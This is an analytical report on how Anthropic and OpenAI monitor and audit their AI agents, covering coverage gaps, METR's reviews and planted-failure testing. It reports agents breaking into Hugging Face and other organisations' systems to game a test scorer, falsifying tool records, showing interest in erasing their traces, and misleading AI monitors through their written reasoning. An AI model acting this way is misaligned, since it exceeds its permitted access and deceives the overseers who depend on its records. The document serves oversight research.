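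*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic eventually found its own incidents by searching stored transcripts. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar objects that an incident in April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The complaint seems fair, since finding misconduct only after a competitor's announcement is some evidence about the monitor's detection rate. But a few incidents in thinly sampled traffic provide little evidence of how the monitor performs on the main platform.

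### Activity without a record

In one case from the Risk Report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use or include it in offline monitoring. The agent started several helper agents, also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster, which people discovered because the jobs were gone.

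Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The helper agents had been running without the usual permission checks. The company has added controls that would very likely have prevented that, but offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. An agent that quietly copied files in the same setting might have left no sign. Gaps in coverage can therefore make it hard to confirm either a harmless or a harmful explanation.

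A monitor can also run without leaving a record of what it found. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content did not block anything in the traffic from outside contractors who rate and test its models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags. Anthropic said that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The traffic amounted to about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people, according to ai.rud.is. Anyone who counted the recorded flags for this traffic over those eleven months would have found none and might have taken that as evidence that the traffic was safe.

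Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could partly make up for the missing filters by checking for misuse afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company ran a newer model, Sonnet 5, over every human turn from the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic set aside deliberate safety testing and found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62. The search covered far more than a sample would have, but its result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous questions, and it could not cover transcripts that Anthropic no longer had.

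### METR's review of the misalignment section

METR, which also examined OpenAI's monitoring, has examined Anthropic's several times. ai.rud.is reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March testing the monitoring pipeline for weaknesses. The tester found several new ones, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. This work tested the system itself, but took place before the summer's incidents and the later extension of coverage.

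METR's October review had a narrower basis. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They accepted the report's main conclusion. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes them as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

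A review of this kind can establish whether a conclusion follows from the facts the company states, but not whether those facts are true. The reviewers had no separate evidence of the sampling rates, the number of flags or the number of human readings. If some of Anthropic's activity never reached the monitor, they could have known about it only if Anthropic had written it down. They were in a similar position to the McKesson & Robbins auditors, who compared the company's stock lists with its own stock records, except that Jurkovic and colleagues openly stated how little they had to work with.

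The reviewers saw more than the public can. Anthropic describes certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted report because, according to ai.rud.is, it wanted to keep the details out of search engines and training data. So the reviewers took some of the undisclosed weaknesses into account when they agreed that risk was low. Readers therefore have a reason to trust the overall rating a little more, but they still have no figure for how large the gaps are.

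Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and reports that none of its conclusions changed. These facts appear in the review's opening statement on scope, access and redactions. Even so, a company that uses such a right to block other reviews can distort the public record, because readers may see only the favourable ones.

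### The November assessment

On November 5 METR published a much deeper study of Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. The study shows what happens to an outside check when reviewers see a great deal but are allowed to publish only part of it, though it did not test the monitoring.

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's text. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power, unreleased models and forecasts, and METR interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration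 to AI.

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For example, METR reported that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers cannot examine the reasoning behind this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

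METR provided a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR considers ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports disagreements within METR's team. A different group with the same access might have reached a different answer, and outsiders would have no way to judge which was right.

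Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

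This is a serious argument for keeping a company's faster training methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding monitoring figures. A competitor would learn nothing about training from how many randomly chosen discarded flags people read. Anthropic has good reason, as OpenAI did, to withhold a list of weak points, but much less reason to withhold the share of activity that a monitor reads, particularly if it gives the figure only for broad categories.

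METR published a companion piece the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it disagreed on a point that matters for Anthropic's safety policy, because it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had private data and the October reviewers did not, but the two reviews covered different sections of the report, so they do not show that access caused METR's disagreement with Anthropic.

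### The check of safety compute

METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety. Pistillo and colleagues write that this check "was removed from scope midway", citing METR's assessment, but do not say who removed it or why. Neither METR's summary of the redactions nor McCandlish's post mentions the check.

The reason for the omission affects how much weight to give it. METR may have run out of time or decided that the question was less important than the others, in which case the gap is unfortunate but is not evidence about Anthropic. If Anthropic withdrew the data, readers should treat the gap as auditors treat a limit imposed by a client, and ask what the data would have shown. Because no reason is given, readers should not assume either that Anthropic refused or that METR ran short of time.

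The omission leaves one of Anthropic's published claims unconfirmed for now. In September, Scripps News reported Anthropic's statement that it uses between 6% and 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. METR may not have meant to verify exactly that range, but a check of safety compute would probably have tested it.

### New terms of access

Anthropic has since agreed to give METR more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The terms differ from those of both earlier studies:

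| | October review | November assessment | Terms announced on October 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The internal Risk Report | Internal data and staff interviews | Internal systems |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information | Narrowly defined redactions, no veto over findings |
| What METR may reveal about redactions | It reported that there were none | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | It may publicly question them without revealing what they hide |

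McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement, so its heavy redactions do not show how the new terms will work. Other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Under the new terms, METR could in principle count the transcripts itself, compare them with the servers' records and draw a random sample of the transcripts that no monitor flagged. It still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR could therefore check the monitoring of Anthropic's own agents this way, but not the monitoring of customers' sessions.

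## Searching old logs after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research then examined OpenAI's stored transcripts of the attack, and Anthropic searched transcripts of its own tests to see whether its models had done anything similar. Unlike the people who run day-to-day monitoring, these reviewers knew roughly what they were looking for. This let them use software to search far more material than people could read, but they risked missing anything that did not fit the search.

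OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, exploit one specified flaw in a program, and retrieve secret data as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

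### The records METR received

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded similar behaviour in training runs since May, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the incident.

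The reviewers worked from two records. The first was a copy of the message board, which the agents had improvised inside a store of software packages. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, and it contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of them began with two letters that the agents used to mark messages, and these made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

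For the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Because the sample was targeted, the reviewers could not use it to estimate what share of the agents on the board had joined the attack. After METR pointed out in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the reviewers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board, whether or not the agent had attacked anything. Financial auditors also start by asking the client to lift a restriction.

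The extra data corrected at least one important misunderstanding. The name PHASEONE kept appearing on the board, and the reviewers had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had given the others hundreds of assignments.

### Checking the search with a random sample

A search for the board's name could still miss agents that had used the board. To test this, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity from July 7 to July 13. But most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's work. Some stopped early, and when an agent's computing environment reset, the most recent part of its record was lost.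 Allowing for these gaps, METR estimated that it had covered "a bit over 90%" of agent activity on the board.

The check was possible because posting a message, unlike most AI activity, left a record both on the board and in the transcript. The sample was small, but if METR traced all 100 messages, it could be 95% confident that the agents in its dataset wrote at least 97% of the board's messages. If two messages were untraced, that minimum would drop to just under 94%.

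A random sample of messages also reveals more about agents that post often than about those that post rarely. Suppose the search had missed 100 agents that posted once each. Their posts would be 100 of about 63,000 ordinary messages, so a sample of 100 would have an 85% chance of including none of them. METR could then have had almost every message but missed one agent in thirteen.

The 90% also applies only to the main board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the software store. METR thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. If the two percentages measured the same thing, the transcripts would cover about 86% of communication through the store. Some agents also exchanged files on other services, though METR's scans suggested that these exchanges were a small minority of the relevant communication.

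With an OpenAI researcher's help, the reviewers also examined the 18.8 million entries that lacked the two-letter marker and concluded that these entries did not look like deliberate messages.

### Relying on an AI model that took part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, a person working full time would need about 65 years to read them all. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already public. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

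The AI reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The human reviewers spot-checked it, but they struggled to understand short passages without a lot of context and had to trust much of it. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR took some time to notice such mistakes and expects that others remain.

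GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change an innocent description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reviewer look at the case, and it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

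Having the same model read more logs would not remove a bias like this, for the same reason that a larger sample does not reduce an auditor's non-sampling risk. A model from a different developer might have helped, although it could have had its own biases. METR found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

### The model nobody could question

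The other 95% or so of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and said that even its own researchers could not use it. METR could read what these agents had written, but it could not ask the model questions or rerun it from a chosen point with different information to see whether it would behave differently.

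Anthropic's experience shows how much such reruns can matter. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Based on the models' written reasoning, the post stated that they had mostly believed these systems were part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. At one point in Claude Mythos 5's transcript, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%. The model still took the harmful actions in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed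 based only on what Claude wrote.

METR's account of why OpenAI's agents acted as they did also relies heavily on written reasoning. The account may well be right, but METR could not check it with the test that changed Anthropic's mind.

### How the limits affect each finding

The gaps in METR's evidence matter much more for some findings than for others:

| METR's finding | Main limit | What a reader can still conclude |
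|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | The transcripts cover one board in one week | The scale is about right, since the missing activity is a small share |
| Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined | The data includes only agents that used the board | Agents on the board usually joined; other agents might not have |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool records | The AI classifier missed known cases | 96 is a minimum |
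| At least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their records | A looser definition gave about 50% | Interest was common, but the percentage depends on the definition |
| No agent erased its earlier record | A successful attempt might leave no trace | Success was unlikely, but possible |
| Agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people | AI reviewers selected the reasoning, and nobody could rerun the main model | This was the agents' stated aim in the cases METR saw |

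The 90% figure in the second row does not show how likely an ordinary agent would be to join an attack if invited. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and METR's analysis left out those that were not on the board. If there were at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board made up no more than 6%. Most of the others may never have come across the board.

METR has a reasonable argument for the finding about erased records. The tampering it saw consisted of small, obvious experiments. If agents had gone on to erase their tracks completely, there should have been some intermediate cases, and METR found none. But a reset deletes recent activity from a transcript, so an agent that had learned to trigger one could have removed the evidence that it did. OpenAI also copied the message board only after agents had gained administrator rights on the system behind it. METR thinks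 it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that originated with the coordinator PHASEONE. This suggests that 30% of the agents in the dataset received such assignments, with a 95% interval from 15% to 49%. The interval is wide, but METR could not have calculated one from a collection of striking quotations.

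### Was it independent?

OpenAI agreed from the start that the reviewers could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

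Critics objected to calling such a report independent. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, and could decline to invite METR next time. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. Some critics wanted investigators to have powers like those of the American agency that investigates plane crashes, which does not need an airline's permission.

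METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected its judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR nevertheless stands by its substantive claims and credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data on request.

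By the standards of financial auditing, the critics are right, because a company may not edit its auditor's opinion. METR's reply is most convincing for findings it could check against records it held, such as the size of the message board, and less convincing about which questions the investigation covered. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would also cover whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, neither of which METR could pursue in its six days at OpenAI.

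Anthropic later gave METR much broader terms to investigate Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic says the initial period is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

### Anthropic's successive searches

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the end of the next day. They involved six test runs. The company has run hacking tests since February 2025, but its July post does not give the period that the search covered. Over the following months, Anthropic searched more and more widely:

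| Published | What Anthropic searched | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | 141,006 runs of hacking tests with possible internet access | Agentic search | Three incidents |
| August 31 | Recent internal tests of unreleased models | Automated monitors | No escapes in runs inside its own sandbox tooling |
| September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | Search for signs of internet access, then review by Claude | The four incidents already known, and none as severe |
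| October 9 | Also tests that use real websites, internal use, and training environments with internet access | Extension of the same review | Several less serious actions |

Anthropic's August result covers only runs that used its own sandbox tooling. Anthropic reported that no model had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, in those runs, although models had taken advantage of faulty settings in some sandboxes without compromising any outside system. All of the known break-ins had happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, so the result gives little reassurance about tests that partners build.

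### The fourth incident

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. It said its July search had "missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to have internet access". Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, then scanned them and found the incident.

Anthropic does not say outright whether these transcripts were among the original 141,006, but its wording suggests that they were not. It describes the original set as the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the others as ones that "also turned out" to have access. It also reports scanning the others after their discovery, as if for the first time. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* calls them "a separate batch". But Anthropic blames the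 omission on its use of an agentic search, presumably one in which an AI agent decides what to look for and which files to open. Such a search could have left these transcripts out of the original set or included them without opening them.

If the transcripts were missing from the list, the problem was the sampling frame. The July result for the 141,006 runs would be as reliable as before, and Anthropic would mainly need a more complete list of tests that could reach the internet. If the transcripts were on the list, the search missed one of four serious incidents and could have missed others among the runs that were supposedly cleared. Three out of four would suggest a detection rate of 75%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. In that case, Anthropic would need to search the same runs again by a better method.

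On either account, the July post would have falsely reassured its readers. It referred to "141,006 evaluation runs where Claude could have obtained internet access", which a reader would naturally take to mean all such runs. It also dated the earliest incidents to April, three months after the incident it had missed.

Anthropic found the gap because it had promised METR a set of transcripts, and OpenAI assembled its larger dataset after METR complained about the smaller one. Asking for the complete set evidently lets an outside reviewer improve coverage before reading anything.

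### The search of 481 million transcripts

After the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models' hacking abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to security, training environments, and logs of helper agents. Software first checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

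Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before this search, although The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives the impression that the search uncovered them. The search added evidence that the material contained no other incidents of that severity.

These four incidents are a poor test of the search because Anthropic designed it after studying them, just as lawyers cannot validate a classifier on the documents they used to correct it. Ordinarily, finding all four would support a detection rate of at least 47% at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for the reports from OpenAI's employees. Here, the search could be excellent at finding incidents like these four but still miss most others.

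Claude's part in the search is a particular concern. Anthropic reports in the same post that it tested part of its usual offline monitoring, which also runs on a Claude model, on the incident transcripts. This monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of that model's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

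METR saw much the same thing in a separate investigation, when another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sided with the agents in the transcripts. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so its reviewer was not entirely misled. But if there was a fifth incident, an AI reviewer could have read the transcript and dismissed it because the agent argued persuasively that it was doing nothing wrong. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having Claude judge the actions before it reads the agent's reasoning.

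The other 472 million transcripts were not examined beyond the first step. They would include any transcript that showed none of the chosen signs of internet access, regardless of what the agent had done.

### The false police tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and appears to have been making up sample content for a form. The police department says its system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to its crime centre. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, which quotes the department calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 8,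 after completing technical checks.

The September result concerned only cases as serious as the four break-ins, so the tip does not contradict it. Anthropic considers the actions it disclosed in October much less serious. They also included submitting real government forms, running commands on a university's server, and getting around charges for public data.

This case shows how the choice of search pattern can leave out a kind of harm. ITmedia reports that Anthropic's review began mainly with hacking tests that were meant to have no internet connection, and only later took in tests that use real websites. Anthropic was looking for models that had got online when they should not have, so a model that was supposed to be online and then misused a website did not fit. The repair depends on why the search did not flag the police tip. The tip may have been outside the material Anthropic searched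 before September 28, the software may have passed over it, or Claude may have read it and judged it too minor to report.

### What a random sample could add

A random sample would probably have missed the break-ins. If Anthropic had read 3,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have had a 12% chance of finding at least one of the six runs behind the first three incidents, assuming its readers recognised every problem. A random sample of 3,000 from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of including at least one of the seven runs behind all four incidents.

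Random sampling is more useful for testing a search for known signs, as METR did with its 100 messages. Anthropic could pick 300 tests at random from a list of every test it has run, perhaps taken from the records of the computers that ran them. Staff would then check whether each run that could have reached the internet was in the set Anthropic searched. If they found no omissions, at 95% confidence no more than 1% of all runs would be wrongly missing. This would take far less work than reading 300 transcripts, and would probably have exposed the missing batch in July if it made up 1% or more of the tests.

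Staff should use network logs, rather than their beliefs about the settings, to decide which runs could have reached the internet. A network log can show that a machine contacted an outside address even when the transcript contains none of the search terms. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly.

Random samples are also better suited to the milder behaviour disclosed in October, some of which may be fairly common. If models send forms they should not send in 1 of every 1,000 web-browsing tests, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts from those tests has a 95% chance of including at least one case. People reading the sample would not need to have thought of false police tips in advance, but they would still have to recognise one.

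## Planted failures as a test of the whole review chain

Reviewers can't say what share of failures they caught unless they know how many there were, and nobody knows that for ordinary AI activity. An elusion test helps little when bad transcripts are very rare, because the sample will probably contain none. A developer can get round this by having someone outside the review team plant a known number of failures in ordinary material, keep a list of them, and later count how many the reviewers caught.

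The count also helps estimate how many real failures there were. Suppose reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted failures, or 60%, and confirm 30 real ones in the same period. If they catch both kinds at the same rate, there were about 50 real failures and the reviewers missed about 20. If real failures are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there were about 100 and the reviewers missed about 70.

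Pistillo and colleagues point to two American precedents for such tests, in airport security and in clinical laboratories.

### Fictitious weapons at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for US airport security, uses software that projects fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of real carry-on bags while screeners are working. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, described the system to a Senate committee on behalf of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the work of federal agencies. The TSA uses the images to measure how well each screener spots prohibited items and to keep screeners alert to objects they rarely see.

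Local managers must check the results every month. A screener who spots a smaller percentage of the images than TSA's secret target must take remedial training. A screener who fails an operational test must immediately stop the duty in which they missed the item, and may return to it only after retraining.

The projected images test a single step, the reading of an X-ray image. To test more of the checkpoint, TSA also sends role players through with knives, guns or simulated bombs.

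Airports were supposed to send their image results to a national database, but many sent nothing for a whole year:

| Fiscal year | Largest airports that reported no results | Smallest airports that reported no results |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| 2010 | 17.9% | 6.9% |
| 2011 | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 17.9% | 6.2% |
| 2013 | 7.1% | 17.9% |
| 2014 | 0% | 18.6% |

The share of airports of all sizes that reported no results peaked at nearly 14% in 2013. TSA officials told GAO that new X-ray machines had software problems, so staff had turned off the fictitious images for long periods. Some older machines could not upload results automatically, and nobody uploaded them by hand. Other airports may have sent only part of their results, and TSA had no procedure for checking which airports had reported.

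Gaps like these limit what a national average can show. The real scores are secret, but suppose screeners at the reporting airports spotted 80% of the images in 2013. If each airport counts equally, the true national figure could be from 69% to 83%, depending on the results at the 14% of airports with missing data. Where the images were switched off, no test results existed to recover.

GAO's *Aviation Security*, the fuller report behind the testimony, records how TSA responded. Starting in October 2016, TSA sent its regions monthly lists of airports with missing data. Staff in one region followed up with four airports on the list, obtained data from three, and found that the fourth had too few passengers. The fix took little effort, and TSA could have made it years earlier. TSA also concluded in 2017 that the images were good for keeping screeners vigilant but not much help in designing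 their training.

In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat its tests with role players at 40 airports, and the results differed from TSA's own at most of them. According to Grover, TSA's figures had probably overstated how well screeners performed. TSA also had a separate set of drills with simulated explosives. In 2014 GAO found that staff at about half of the airports with body scanners had reported no results from these drills over two years, and that TSA did not enforce its own order to hold them.

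### Laboratory samples with known results

Pistillo and colleagues describe how clinical laboratories in the United States must process test samples alongside samples from real patients or face sanctions. The laboratories aren't told the correct results for the test samples. Comparing their reports with those results can show when a laboratory has missed a disease or reported one that isn't there.

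This kind of test covers only the steps after the sample arrives, so it cannot show whether a nurse put the wrong patient's name on a tube. It works best if staff can't tell which samples are tests, since otherwise they could take more care over those than over a patient's blood.

### How AI companies test their monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic already plant failures, but mainly to test their automated monitors. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how the two companies check their offline monitoring. Both use what the study calls synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do, and count how many the monitor flags. The study found no other company that had published information about this kind of monitoring.

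GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well either company's monitoring works overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged transcripts get through the later filters to a human reader. GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

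The study recommends that companies:

- report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring sends to human review;
- report the share of those that the human reviewers escalate;
- report the time between an attack and its detection;
- make the synthetic attacks similar to what a real attack might look like.

Multiplying the first three shares gives an estimate of how often the whole process works, provided real failures are spread across deployments in the same way as the monitored activity. A company that publishes only the monitor's flag rate leaves out the other parts of the calculation.

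A high flag rate may also apply to only a narrow set of failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring of its training runs on known reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. The monitoring reliably caught about 90% of them. That is useful evidence only about the kinds of cheating Anthropic already knew about.

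### The miss rate from end to end

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed in November 2026 that American policymakers set a reporting standard for companies that increasingly delegate their research to AI agents. One of the standard's measures is the end-to-end miss rate. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change that creates a backdoor, across all of its agents' activity and report the share that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers identified.

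Suppose a developer plants 200 failures. By chance, 20 of them land in settings that no monitor covers. The monitors flag 150 of the other 180, and the people who read the flagged transcripts recognise 120 of those as real problems.

| Stage | Failures entering | Failures passed on | Success rate of the stage | Failures lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 200 | 180 | 90% | 20 |
| Monitor | 180 | 150 | 83% | 30 |
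| Human review | 150 | 120 | 80% | 30 |
| Whole chain | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 |

The full review chain missed 80 of the 200 planted failures, or 40%. With 200 failures planted at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 47%. The developer could truthfully announce that its monitor detects 83% of planted failures, but a reader might take this to mean that 17% get through, which is less than half of the 40% that did.

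The two figures also support different conclusions from a clean report. If each real failure had an 83% chance of being caught, finding none would rule out two or more failures at 95% confidence. With a 60% chance, finding none would rule out only four or more. Both limits assume that failures occur at random across all the activity and that the chain catches each one independently.

The breakdown also shows that perfecting human review would help most. With the other two stages unchanged, full coverage would cut the miss rate to 33%, a perfect monitor to 28%, and perfect human review to 25%. The monitor and the human reviewers each miss 30 failures, but perfecting the monitor would help less because the reviewers would miss some of the extra failures it flagged.

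Pistillo and colleagues include the human reviewers because they are the last line of defence when monitors fail and the least tested part of the process. Apollo has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. It knows of no published test of the people who read what the monitors flag, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

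People can also make mistakes by trusting the AI that prepared the material. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and the people it advised chose that option 86% of the time. A reviewer who reads a monitor's summary before the transcript might be similarly swayed, although choosing between options is a different task from spotting misconduct.

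The example is optimistic in assuming that every flagged failure reaches a person. At Anthropic, automated filters cut each week's flags to about 50 before people read them. If such filters passed on only one in ten of the flagged failures, 15 of the 150 would reach a person, who might recognise 12. The miss rate for the whole chain would be 94%, while the monitor's own detection rate would still be 83%. Fifteen cases would also be too few to estimate the readers' recognition rate precisely, because 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 52% to 96%.

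Planted failures alone cannot show whether reviewers can tell real problems from false alarms, because a reviewer who confirmed every flag as a real problem would catch every planted failure that reached them. Charnock and colleagues write that good monitoring should limit false alarms as well as misses, and the same applies to human reviewers. The developer should also mix in transcripts that look suspicious but are known to be harmless, and report how many of them the reviewers wrongly confirm.

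### Time from action to remedy

A failure that reviewers catch after a month may already have done its damage. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a companion measure that adds up the delays from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy.

In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another 2.5 hours. About nine-tenths of the total time passed after the review began. A company that published only its detection time could report 15 minutes for an incident that lasted nearly three hours. OpenAI's newer control room would shorten the 2.5-hour delay only if most of it came after somebody had decided to stop the run.

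A sudden rise in flags could make the delays much longer. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 transcripts a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company would probably speed up in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough. They suggest that governments treat a lengthening delay as a warning. The warning would be ambiguous, because a badly adjusted monitor would also lengthen the delay if it produced thousands of false alarms.

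They also want companies to report separately any flags that AI agents resolve without a person. Otherwise a company could shorten its average time by removing people from the process.

The average is also flawed because it leaves out failures nobody catches. In the worked example, 80 of the 200 planted failures never receive a remedy. If reviewers remedy 90 of the other 120 within a day, the company could say that it remedied 75% of confirmed failures within a day. Those 90 are 45% of all planted failures. I think the second figure is better to publish, because a company cannot improve it by catching only the easy cases quickly.

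### Planted failures may be too easy

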